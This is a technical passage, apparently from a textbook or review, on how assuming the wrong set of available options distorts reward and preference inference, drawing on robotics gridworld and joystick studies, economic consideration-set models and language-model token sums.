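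Class B1 does not exist, because an assumed menu that only leaves options out cannot contain anything the person lacked. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases where the best option is missing from the assumed menu. Their simulated person always picks the best available option, so the robot would immediately observe a choice outside the assumed menu.

The results in the table come from four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. Each square has a lava level between 0 and 1, and the bottom right corner is the goal. A path starts in the top left corner and lasts at most 35 steps. Its reward depends on three weights, one each for lava, reaching the goal and every step. The robot is given the goal weight and has to infer the other two from a single demonstration.

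For each gridworld, the researchers collected every path that is optimal under at least one reward, and drew the true and assumed menus at random from this collection. They drew six pairs of menus in each of the four gridworlds, which made 24 cases per class. In every case the robot learned twice from the same demonstration, once with the true menu and once with the assumed one. *Regret* is the true reward the robot earns after learning with the true menu, minus what it earns after learning with the assumed one, so it is negative when the assumed menu leads to more reward.

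The median regret was zero in all five classes, so a wrong menu often did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The averages differ because of a minority of cases with high regret. In class B3, one case had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases, and the standard error of the mean is about 1.3. The experiment shows that regret in B3 can be very large, but it does not give a precise estimate of the average. The gap between B2 and the A classes is also too small to be sure it is real with 24 cases each.

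Freedman and colleagues also compared how certain the robot was with each menu. Classes A1 and A3 tended to make it overconfident, while A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident. The results for A1 and A2 are odd because an extra rejected option should normally narrow down the rewards that fit, so a menu with additions should make the robot more confident. The paper doesn't explain why the opposite happened.

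### When the choice is the worst option on the assumed menu

The disasters in class B3 happen because the person's best available option looks like the worst one on the assumed menu. Suppose the person has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The assumed menu leaves out the worse path and adds several shorter ones with less lava. The demonstrated path is then the longest on the assumed menu and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants to spend as long as possible in lava, when they actually want to avoid it.

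If the assumed menu keeps the rejected path, as in class B2, the robot can compare the choice with at least one worse option. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the robot learned correctly that the person dislikes lava, but still concluded that the person likes long paths. The café example works the same way. If someone chooses a medium coffee once and the assumed menu is small, medium and large, the most likely value of $\theta$ is 0. If the assumed menu leaves out the small cup, medium becomes the smallest option. The likelihood then keeps rising as $\theta$ falls, so no finite value maximizes it.

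Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a menu that is too large rather than too small, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. Crawford and colleagues instead build small menus from options that people have been seen to choose. Freedman and colleagues' suggestion has a drawback within their own scheme, because a larger assumed menu is more likely to contain something that the person would have preferred but did not have, which turns A2 into B2. The café and peanut examples show what can happen then.

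In a further experiment, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random menu with a plausible human bias. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people may take the word "goal" to mean the place where one stops. The robot also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person never considered that path, so they demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot inferred that the person had deliberately rejected the lava-free path, and its regret was 0.666. This is a single case, but the error came from one natural difference in what the person and the robot thought the task allowed.

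Short-sightedness can restrict a menu too. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person in a gridworld who plans no more than four steps ahead, and so goes for a nearby reward because a distant one is out of range. A robot that assumes the softmax rule over full plans infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one, even though the person never considered the distant one. Across random environments and a driving task, a wrong assumption about how people choose did far more damage than irrationality of a kind the robot knew about.

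### When the errors cancel

In the table of results, the figures for classes A1 and A2 are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this. It says that the expected regret of a wrong menu is exactly zero under the following assumptions:

- The true and assumed menus come from a symmetric distribution, so every pair of menus is as likely as the same pair swapped.
- The person would make the same choice from either menu.
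- The robot updates its beliefs with the softmax rule, using the same prior and the same rationality for both menus, and then maximises expected reward.

To see why, let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns after seeing choice $c$ and assuming menu $C$. If the true menu is $C_1$ and the assumed menu is $C_2$, the regret is $R(C_1, c) - R(C_2, c)$. By the second assumption, swapping the menus doesn't change $c$, so the regret becomes $R(C_2, c) - R(C_1, c)$. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the average regret is zero.

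A robot sometimes learns more about the reward from a wrong menu than from the right one. Suppose the person picks the best of all possible paths, and the robot wrongly believes that the menu included five more paths. The person would have turned those down anyway, so the robot is right to infer that the chosen path is better than those five.

The theorem is of limited use in practice. Individual cases still go wrong when the average is zero, as the standard deviation of 0.49 shows. Symmetry requires the learner to leave options out as often as it adds them, but Crawford and colleagues point out that researchers often assume one common menu for all consumers, which is likely to be larger than what some of them really had. The second assumption excludes every case where the person would have picked the missing option, including the peanuts and the café.

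Later papers have cited different parts of these findings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that some wrong menus cause no loss, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, mention that the effect can be catastrophic. Both are accurate, but the second matters more to someone building a reward learner, because a wrong menu is harmless only under conditions that they cannot check without knowing the true menu.

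### Why the error stays hidden

Under the softmax rule, every option on the assumed menu has a positive probability whatever the reward, so the learner can always explain a choice from that menu, however surprising, by adjusting the reward. A single choice proves the menu wrong only if it comes from outside the menu, because it then has probability zero under every reward. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot that sees such a choice should fall back on some safe default behaviour.

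Mistakes in an assumed menu are also harder to detect when the menu is large, because fewer choices can fall outside it. A menu that includes everything will never produce a warning. The supermarket robot had both packs of peanuts on its list, so the shopper's choice of either one could not have alerted it to a mistake.

Many choices together can sometimes give reason to doubt the model when a single choice cannot. With its estimate of −0.41, the café learner expects 21% of purchases to be large coffees, so a few hundred receipts without any would be reason to suspect that the model is wrong. This check works only because the model makes the three sizes share one weight. With a separate reward for each size, the learner could fit the sales arbitrarily closely by giving the large cup a very low reward. A sufficiently flexible neural network can hide a wrong menu in the same way. Choices made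 under changing menus or prices provide better evidence, because missing options then make people respond in ways that a model with full menus does not allow.

### Does a small error in the menu matter?

Freedman and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when the assumed menu is wrong, but they give no general rule for how large an error a learner can tolerate. Theoretical work on a broader version of this problem, in which any part of the model of human choice may be wrong, has reached differing conclusions.

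Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to errors in the model of choice, since very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They call a model robust to a given error if the learned reward is guaranteed to stay within a set distance of the true one. This distance is zero only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Their definition of robustness also requires that the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out, so it covers exactly the errors that give no warning. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that nearly all models of choice are sensitive to mistakes about the environment, such as where an action leads. Such a mistake can also produce a wrong menu, if the learner thinks the person could have reached a place that they could not. However, that paper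 required the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, and it notes that small mistakes would presumably lead to similar optimal policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They do prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but their proof needs a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the actions in the data. If the choice probabilities depend on the reward parameters in a sufficiently regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity, they obtain a bound:

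$$\text{expected squared error in the reward parameters} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence},$$

where the KL divergence runs from the person's true choice probabilities to the assumed ones, and $c$ is larger when the choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

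The bound is useful for menus because the divergence is easy to calculate when the assumed menu contains the true one. Every true probability is then $1/s(\theta)$ times the assumed one, so the divergence is $-\log s(\theta)$. If the chooser would have picked one of the added options 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.01. In the café it is 1.09, since the customer would have bought a large coffee two times out of three. If the assumed menu lacks something that the person does pick, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The divergence therefore stays small even when the learner adds many options to the menu, provided that the person would hardly ever have picked any of them. Checking that condition requires some information about the person's reward before learning starts.

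### Evidence from people

All the choosers in Freedman and colleagues' experiments were simulated. They always picked the best option they had, and except in the goal test their menus were random, which the researchers call unrealistic. The closest later test in reward learning comes from Hong and colleagues, who had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing position. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it into the assumed model step by step. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came closer to the human policy. The players and the model had the same controls, so the study tested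 errors in skill and doesn't show what happens when the menu is wrong.

The economics paper *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) tested how a wrong menu affects estimates of customers' tastes, using data from 54 snack vending machines that reported their sales and stock every four hours for a year. It estimated tastes once assuming that every product was always in stock, and once correcting for products that had sold out. The two versions predicted nearly the same total sales for a fully stocked machine, 245 and 250 snacks a week.

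The versions' predictions differed more for what happens when products run out. Conlon and Mortimer simulated a machine without the two best-selling products in each category. The corrected model predicted a lost profit 8% to 12% higher than the model that assumed full stock. In one specification, the predicted loss on crisps was \$10.32 with the correction and \$2.41 without it. The uncorrected version also implied that customers would buy fewer of the remaining pastries once the most popular ones had gone. The corrected figures are also estimates, so the comparison can't show the exact error, but it suggests that a model with the wrong menu can predict sales well under familiar conditions and fail when the options change. This is a serious weakness for reward learning, because inferred rewards are usually meant for use in new situations.

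A stock record can show that a machine had run out of crisps, but not that a customer overlooked them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (*Econometrica*, 2021) studies this harder case using data on the deductibles that households chose for their car insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had picked from a limited menu. With limited menus, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data. Nobody observed which deductibles each household had considered, so these conclusions rest on the assumption that households weigh risks as expected utility theory prescribes.

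## Inferring which options the chooser had

A learner that does not know the menu can try to estimate it along with the reward. In robotics, this means guessing from a few demonstrations what else one person could have shown the robot. Economists usually have choices from thousands of people, and they estimate how often each possible menu occurs. Both approaches need extra assumptions, because the same choice could have come from a short menu or a long one.

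### Building a menu around the demonstration

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person steers the arm with a joystick and must carefully coordinate many joints to keep the cup upright. An expert could do this, but this person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot has to work out whether the person wanted to carry the coffee or spill it.

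Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person could have demonstrated anything the arm can physically do. Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely at the start. One is minus the share of coffee spilled, and the other is plus that share. With a rationality of 5, the softmax rule gives these beliefs after one demonstration that spills 75%:

| Assumed menu (share of coffee spilled) | Belief that the person wants the cup upright |
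|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.08 |
| 75%, 100% | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.50 |

If the robot assumes the longest menu, it infers that the person likes spilling, since most of the alternatives would have spilled less. If it assumes the only alternative was to spill everything, the same demonstration is evidence that the person dislikes spilling.

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore build the assumed menu from paths that are similar to the demonstration or simpler than it. The robot starts with the demonstrations themselves as the menu and adds variants of each one. It then applies the softmax rule with a normalising constant that sums over this menu only. Write $\xi$ for the demonstrated path, $U = (u_1, u_2, \dots)$ for a sequence of joystick commands and $g(U)$ for the path that those commands produce. The robot generates variants in three ways:

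- **Noisy deformations** imitate small slips of the hand. The robot draws a random $\sigma$ and bends the path to $\xi + A\sigma$, where $A$ sets the shape of the bend.
- **Sparse inputs** imitate a person who steers less. The robot looks for commands that minimise $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$, so that the path stays close to the original but uses fewer or smaller commands.
- **Consistent inputs** imitate a person who holds the joystick steady. Here the robot minimises $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|^2$, which penalises changes from one command to the next.

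The number $\lambda$ sets how much similarity the robot gives up for simplicity. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that such settings need tuning and may depend on the environment.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are close to the limit of what the person can do, and this assumption partly determines what it infers. For example, someone who does not care how much coffee spills might tilt the cup carelessly. If random jolts tend to tip the cup further, most of the variants spill more than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that this person wants the cup upright too.

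### Why the robot cannot wait to see the menu

A more cautious robot might add an option to the menu only after the person has demonstrated it. Jonnavittula and Losey show that this would take far too long, because people teaching a task rarely demonstrate bad options. We scale the rewards so that the worst option on the person's menu has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. We write $n$ for the number of options and $k$ for the person's rationality.

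The worst option is most likely to appear when only one option has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0, since this makes the normalising constant as small as possible. The constant is then $e^k + n - 1$, and the worst option's probability in any one demonstration is 1 divided by that number. The probability of seeing it at least once in $N$ demonstrations is therefore at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n - 2 + e^k}{n - 1 + e^k}\right)^N.$$

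In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a person with a rationality of 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely. After 50 demonstrations, the probability that the robot has seen the cup turned over is at most 29%. The probability would be about 3% after five demonstrations, and reaching 95% would take roughly 450.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Jonnavittula and Losey simulated users with different levels of rationality in four environments and gave each user a handicap. One steered a point around lava but could see only a short distance. Another balanced a pole and a third landed a spacecraft, and neither could change commands quickly. The last had to bring three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The robot chose among a small set of rewards that the researchers had written by hand. Robots with generated menus were able to infer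 from these poor demonstrations what the users wanted. A robot that assumed the users could do anything was more certain of its conclusions than a robot that knew the true menu.

Ten students then taught a real arm with seven joints, using a joystick with two axes. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks:

- dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, which required rotating the arm, although the joystick controlled only its position
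- stacking a marker precisely while the system added noise to the arm's motion
- carrying coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it moved sideways

The full method estimated the reward weights more accurately than the standard approach and led to behaviour with lower regret. It also did better than a version that used only noisy deformations, so the simpler variants were useful. In a survey, students rated it significantly higher than both alternatives ($p < 0.01$).

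In every task, the researchers made it impossible for the students to demonstrate what they wanted, which is a fair test of the problem the method addresses. They did not test skilled users who could have done better and deliberately did not, and those users are the most likely to mislead this robot.

### Is it safer to assume too much or too little?

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that a robot unsure of the menu underestimate it. Freedman and colleagues showed in gridworld experiments how much harm a wrong menu can do, and they suggested assuming a large menu instead. The two groups also disagree about which error makes a robot overconfident.

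Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who always picks the best available option and a robot that correctly models the person this way. A reward then either fits the demonstration or is impossible. Adding options to the assumed menu can only rule out more rewards, and removing options can only leave more rewards possible. They conclude that assuming too large a menu makes the robot overconfident, and assuming too small a menu makes it overcautious.

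The other two propositions describe the worst cases. If the assumed menu is too large, the robot can become certain of a wrong reward, because the menu may include an option that the person would have preferred but could not take. If the menu is too small, the worst outcome is that the robot learns nothing, which happens when the demonstration is the only option on the menu. The robot never rules out the true reward when the menu is too small, because the best option on a menu is still the best after others are removed.

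Freedman and colleagues measured overconfidence using the entropy of the robot's belief, which is high when the belief is spread over many rewards. They subtracted the entropy under the assumed menu from the entropy under the true menu, so a positive difference means overconfidence. When both menus contained the best option, the average difference was +0.256 for assumed menus that were too small and −0.256 for those that were too large. These signs are the opposite of what Jonnavittula and Losey's first proposition predicts.

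The papers make different assumptions about noise. Freedman and colleagues' simulated person also chose perfectly, but their robot's model allowed for mistakes, so no choice could rule out a reward completely. To see why this matters, suppose each option has one feature, whose weight in the reward is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The person picks the option whose feature is 1, and the robot assumes a rationality of 1.

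| Features on the assumed menu | Belief in weight +1 | Entropy of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Let the true weight be +1 and the true menu be the one in the first row. Adding a worse option makes the robot overconfident, as Jonnavittula and Losey predict. Adding a better option makes it less certain, because the choice now looks mediocre under both weights. If the robot assumed perfect choice, the last menu would rule out both weights, since the chosen option is best under neither. The proposition therefore applies only if at least one candidate reward remains possible.

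It also needs a fairly even starting belief. If the robot begins 98% sure of one reward and a larger menu rules that reward out, the robot ends up less certain than before.

The example agrees with one of Freedman and colleagues' results. In their goal test, the robot's menu contained a better path that the person had never considered, and the entropy measure was −0.614, which means the robot was underconfident. The example does not agree with their average of −0.256 for menus that were too large, because every option added to those menus was worse than the person's choice. But this one-feature example can't prove that average wrong, because their robot was learning two weights, and an option that is worse under the true weights can be better under others.

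There is another reason to treat the sign with caution. Freedman and colleagues explain that a wrong menu can improve behaviour by making the robot more confident in the true reward. Menus that were too large did improve behaviour slightly on average, but judging by the entropy figures, they made the robot less confident. This is possible because a belief can move closer to the truth and still become more spread out. Even so, these signs alone are not enough to justify a choice of menu size.

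The two recommendations also rest on different comparisons. Freedman and colleagues averaged over random menus, while Jonnavittula and Losey compared worst cases. Jonnavittula and Losey also considered only assumed menus that lie entirely inside the true menu or contain it. The worst failures in Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds came from menus that did neither, because they left out poor options and added better ones.

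The contents of the assumed menu therefore matter more than its size. Options that the person certainly could have picked but turned down are useful evidence, however many there are, but including even one attractive option that the person may not have had is dangerous. The best paths are often out of reach for people who struggle with a joystick, so Jonnavittula and Losey's advice suits them better. A large menu is reasonable for an expert who can do nearly anything the robot can.

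### Separating attention from preference

Economists face the same problem when they study shoppers, commuters or patients. Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that a choice reveals what the person likes best if the menu contained every feasible option, but nothing about their preferences if they had or considered only one option. Most choices probably fall between these extremes, and the researcher does not know where.

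Charles Manski proposed a general model of this in 1977, in which each chooser draws a menu at random from an unknown distribution. Write $m(D)$ for the probability of drawing menu $D$. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

$$P(c) = \sum_D m(D)\, P(c \mid D).$$

The researcher observes only the left-hand side and wants to know both factors on the right. Manski also proposed a simpler version, which applied researchers often use. Each option enters the menu independently with its own probability, and at least one default option is always available. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) studied a similar model as a theory of attention, in which the chooser has fixed preferences but does not notice every option. The menu is then the consideration set, meaning the options the chooser notices, and it is the only source of randomness in the choices.

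Suppose an office worker prefers the canteen's soup to its sandwiches, and prefers either one to the apple in their bag. The soup is in a corner, so the worker notices it on only 30% of days, and buys it on those days. They notice the sandwiches on 80% of days, independently of the soup. They buy a sandwich when they notice the sandwiches but not the soup, which happens on $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of days. On the remaining 14%, they eat the apple.

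A learner that uses the softmax rule and assumes the worker always sees every option will conclude that sandwiches are better than soup by $\log(0.56/0.30) = 0.62$ at $\beta = 1$. More days of data will not correct this. A learner that allows for limited attention still cannot tell from these purchases which food the worker prefers, because a worker who prefers sandwiches would make the same purchases if they noticed sandwiches on 56% of days and soup on 68%.

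### Changing what is on offer

Removing one dish from the canteen could distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts, assuming that the removal does not change how often the worker notices the other dish.

| Explanation | Both on sale | No sandwiches | No soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup, notices soup 30% and sandwiches 80% | soup 30%, sandwich 56% | soup 30% | sandwich 80% |
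| Prefers sandwiches, notices soup 68% and sandwiches 56% | soup 30%, sandwich 56% | soup 68% | sandwich 56% |
| Softmax rule, notices everything | soup 30%, sandwich 56% | soup 68% | sandwich 80% |

If soup sales stay the same when the sandwiches run out, the worker was already buying soup whenever they noticed it. Each explanation implies a different pair of results, so the canteen needs to try both changes to tell the three apart.

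This result depends on the worker noticing each dish independently. Molinari describes a weaker condition due to Cattaneo, Ma, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2019), which requires only that removing an option never makes any of the remaining consideration sets less likely. Under this condition, if people choose $c$ less often after $b$ disappears, they must prefer $c$ to $b$. If they preferred $b$, they would choose $c$ only from consideration sets without $b$. Removing $b$ would not make any of those sets less likely, so the share of $c$ could not fall.

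Such a drop is unusual. Under the softmax rule and many other models of choice, removing an option never lowers another option's share. None of the three explanations in the table produces a drop, so the canteen could learn nothing about its customer's preferences from Cattaneo and colleagues' condition alone. A researcher who makes fewer assumptions about attention needs to see more unusual behaviour before inferring a preference.

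### Watching the same person choose again

Repeated choices by the same person can also reveal the menu. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, assume that each person's menu stays the same for a while but their taste varies from one purchase to the next. If many people buy a product but each buys it rarely, many people consider it but usually prefer something else. If only a few people buy it but they buy it often, few people consider it, but those few like it.

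A brand might have a 20% market share in each of two towns. In the first, everyone considers it and buys it one time in five. In the second, a fifth of the people consider nothing else, and the rest never consider it. The towns look the same in data with one purchase per person. With two purchases per person, 4% of people in the first town buy the brand both times, compared with 20% in the second.

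In general, two purchases are not enough, and Aguiar and Kashaev need at least three. They adapt an argument from earlier work on measurement error by Yingyao Hu. Let $F$ be a table with one column for each menu, which holds the probability of each option given that menu. For simplicity, let these probabilities be the same at every purchase. Let $M$ be a diagonal matrix of the menus' frequencies. The joint probabilities of the first two purchases form the matrix

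$$P = F M F^{\top},$$

which many different combinations of $F$ and $M$ could produce. Now count only the people whose third purchase was option $k$. Their first two purchases form the matrix $P_k = F M \Lambda_k F^{\top}$, where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ holds the probability of $k$ under each menu. If there are as many menus as options and $F$ is invertible, then

$$P_k P^{-1} = F \Lambda_k F^{-1}.$$

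The columns of $F$ are therefore the eigenvectors of a matrix that the researcher can estimate, and they are unique if each menu gives $k$ a different probability. A zero in a column shows that the corresponding menu does not contain that option.

That last step requires people to choose everything on their menu with positive probability. In practice, Aguiar and Kashaev have to treat very small estimates as zero, and they set the limit at 1%. In the coffee cup example, a person with a rationality of 5 turns the cup over in only 0.7% of demonstrations, so that option would be counted as never chosen. Shoppers switch between brands often enough for the method to recover their menus, but it would miss options that a careful teacher rarely chooses.

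The method also limits the number of different menus. With three purchases per person, there can be no more menus than options, so at most five of the 31 possible menus can occur when there are five options. Aguiar and Kashaev call this restriction sparsity. Nested menus satisfy their conditions. For example, people who walk to lunch can reach a few restaurants, people with bicycles can reach those and some more, and people with cars can reach all of them. Without any restriction on the menus, their general guarantee requires at least $2Y + 1$ choices per person for $Y$ options, or eleven choices for five options.

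### Breakfast cereal

Aguiar and Kashaev applied their method to American households that often bought breakfast cereal. They used three consecutive purchases by each of 47,509 households between 2016 and 2018, and grouped the products into five brands. About 40% of the households considered all five brands, and about 16% considered only one. Roughly 58% considered Quaker, while about 80% considered each of the other brands.

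The menus strongly affected the estimated response to prices. When the researchers assumed that everyone considered all five brands, the price coefficient was −16.11. It was −5.84 for households that did consider all five, and −56.46 for those that considered every brand except Quaker. In the largest market, the full-menu model implied that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would cut its sales by 2.4%, while the model with varying menus implied a cut of 0.7%.

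The details may be unreliable. The researchers estimated the menus separately in 34 markets, with an average of about 1,400 households in each. In their own simulations with five nested menus, the method found all five in only 29% of runs with 2,000 people, compared with 93.5% of runs with 50,000. They also take the small number of common menus in each market as support for sparsity, but their method allowed at most five menus per market.

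Habit is another possible explanation. A household that buys the same brand three times may have considered nothing else, or it may have repeated its last purchase. Aguiar and Kashaev argue that the purchases, usually a week apart, cover too short a period for habits to form. They also extend the method to choices that depend on the previous one, but that version needs at least five purchases per household, and the cereal data have three. The result is therefore good evidence against assuming full menus, but weaker evidence about which menus the households had.

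### Variables that move only attention or only preference

An advertisement might make people notice a product without changing how much they like it. Suppose the canteen puts up a sign and the worker now notices the soup on 60% of days instead of 30%. If the worker prefers soup, sandwich purchases fall from 56% to 32% of days. If the worker prefers sandwiches, the sign doesn't affect sandwich purchases, because the worker buys soup only on days when they don't notice the sandwiches. The canteen can therefore learn which the worker prefers by checking whether sandwich purchases fall.

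The opposite kind of variable changes preferences and leaves attention alone. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, use insurance prices in this way. In their simplest case there are two policies, and everyone considers policy $b$. A share $\varphi$ of people also considers policy $a$. If $F(x)$ is the share of people who would prefer $a$ at price $x$, the share that buys it is

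$$P(a \mid x) = \varphi\, F(x).$$

At any one price, low sales of $a$ could mean that few people consider it or that few prefer it. But if the price becomes so favourable that everyone would prefer $a$, then $F(x) = 1$, and anyone who still doesn't buy it must not have considered it. Suppose 15% of people buy $a$ at the usual price, and this share levels off at 60% however good the price gets. Then 60% of people consider the policy, and $0.15/0.60 = 25\%$ of people would prefer it at the usual price.

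If the price never becomes that favourable, the data give only a range. For example, if the highest observed share is 45%, then between 45% and 100% of people consider $a$, and between 15% and 33% would prefer it at the usual price.

The calculation also assumes that attention does not depend on preference. If cautious people look harder for safe policies, and the strength of this link is unknown, each sales figure depends on two unknowns and the method fails. Barseghyan and colleagues can still separate attention from preference when the dependence takes particular forms, such as attention jumping at a single level of risk aversion.

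The main difficulty is finding a variable that affects only preferences or only the menu. In their basic argument, Barseghyan and colleagues assume that price affects preferences but not attention. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest using price as a variable that affects only the menu, because a higher price can make a product unaffordable without changing how much people like it. Yet in their own cereal estimates, they include price in the reward and assume that it does not affect the menus. A discount that comes with a bright sticker probably affects both preferences and attention, in which case neither method is valid.

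### Giving a range instead of one answer

A researcher who trusts none of these assumptions can find which preferences fit the data under almost any pattern of menus. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* does this by assuming only a minimum menu size. It studies car insurance with five possible deductibles and assumes that each household considered at least three. At most two deductibles can then be missing from a household's menu, so the household must have chosen one of its three favourites.

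This gives an inequality for each group of options, such as the two lowest deductibles. The share of households that choose from the group cannot be larger than the share that have at least one of its members among their top three options. The method keeps every distribution of risk aversion that satisfies all the inequalities. It allows menus to depend on preferences in any way.

The 95% confidence interval for average risk aversion among 111,890 households is wide. Risk aversion is easiest to read as a risk premium, the amount someone would pay on top of the expected loss of \$100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing \$1,000. The table compares the interval, expressed as a risk premium, with the intervals from two models that specify how menus arise.

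| Assumption about menus | Risk premium implied by average risk aversion |
|---|---|
| At least three of the five deductibles, otherwise unrestricted | \$62 to \$307 |
| All menus of a given size equally likely | \$115 to \$117 |
| Each deductible enters with its own probability, as in Manski's simpler model | \$211 to \$216 |

Both models that specify the menus give precise estimates, but these differ by almost \$100. Their precision comes from assumptions that the researchers cannot verify. The model in which all menus of a given size are equally likely has an estimated average inside the wide range, but the inequalities reject it because other features of its distribution do not fit.

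Barseghyan and colleagues' point estimates also depend on assumptions. They assumed that each deductible has its own probability of entering the menu, applied this model to three types of insurance, and estimated that households were strongly risk averse on average. The inequalities for car insurance alone are also consistent with low risk aversion.

The \$200 deductible is some of the clearest evidence of limited menus. For every household, lowering the deductible from \$250 to \$200 cost exactly as much as lowering it from \$200 to \$100. A household that found the first step worth the money should have found the second a better deal, because it removes twice as much risk for the same price. The \$200 deductible was therefore almost never the best of the five, yet 15.2% of households chose it, while only 1.1% chose \$100 and 13.7% chose \$250. A household could sensibly choose \$200 if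 the better alternative was missing from its menu. It could also have misunderstood the prices, a possibility the model excludes.

Even this cautious method reveals nothing unless the researcher can assume that menus have at least two options or knows an upper limit on how common one-option menus are. The cereal study suggests that the two-option assumption can also be false, since about 16% of households there considered only one brand.

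### What these methods require

All the economic methods start from a complete list of options and try to infer which of them each person had. The lists are short. Aguiar and Kashaev's procedure takes less than a minute with five options and about six hours with ten. The inequalities in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* remain manageable for 101 deductibles when the options are naturally ordered from risky to safe and the model has no separate noise term for each option. With such noise terms, 17 options produce 324,513 inequalities and require more than 19 hours of computing.

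The same options also have to come up repeatedly. A household buys from the same five cereal brands every week, and thousands of other households choose from those brands too. But the expert who answered the professor's email wrote one reply, and the next email will call for a different set of replies. The only complete list of possible replies is every string of words. Advertising and price changes also have no obvious counterpart in the email case.

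Jonnavittula and Losey's method needs no such list and works from a few demonstrations, but it needs a way to generate options that the person could have chosen and that are probably worse. This is fairly easy with a joystick, because nearly every user can produce small slips and simpler commands.

Molinari also mentions collecting richer data so that researchers no longer have to guess the menu. In the email example, researchers could ask the expert to save rejected drafts. These would not include everything the expert could have written, but each would be an option the expert certainly had and turned down.

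## How large the menu is for a language model

The only complete list of replies to the professor's email is every string of tokens, and no computer can sum over that many whole responses. The size of the vocabulary alone is not the obstacle, since Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and sums over all of them each time it writes one.

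### A sum over tokens and a sum over responses

To pick its next token, a language model computes a score $s(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ and applies the softmax rule:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{s(y_t)}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{s(v)}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written so far. For Llama 3 the sum has 128,000 terms. A response of 100 tokens takes 100 such sums, or 12.8 million terms in all, which is routine.

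A normalising constant over whole responses has one term for each string. With 128,000 possibilities at each of 100 positions, the number of strings is

$$128{,}000^{100} = 1.28^{100} \times 10^{500} \approx 10^{511}.$$

Computing a reward for every possible string is impractical even for strings much shorter than 100 tokens. There are $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ strings of five tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to pre-train its largest model. That is about one operation per five-token string, and a neural network needs far more than that to compute a reward.

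The two sums are easy to confuse because "action" can mean a token or a whole response. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define an action as one token in their formal model. Elsewhere they describe the size of the action space as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length, which is the number of possible strings of that length.

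The recursion that Ziebart and colleagues used to handle a huge menu of taxi routes does not help for a language model. Different taxi routes can meet at the same junction, where one calculation for the rest of the trip serves all of them. But responses that begin differently remain different strings, however similar their endings are, so the possible responses form a tree, and working backwards through it means visiting every branch.

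Giving a reward to each token does not change this. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn token-by-token rewards from expert solutions to maths and coding problems. Their normalising constant still runs over complete solutions, and they estimate it from samples because they consider the exact calculation intractable.

### Why supervised fine-tuning avoids the larger sum

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a language model to give demonstrations a high probability. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a response with $T$ tokens is

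$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( s_t(y_t) - \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{s_t(v)} \Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$. Every sum inside the brackets runs over the vocabulary. No sum over other responses appears, because a policy that is normalised at each step is also normalised over whole responses. For responses of two tokens,

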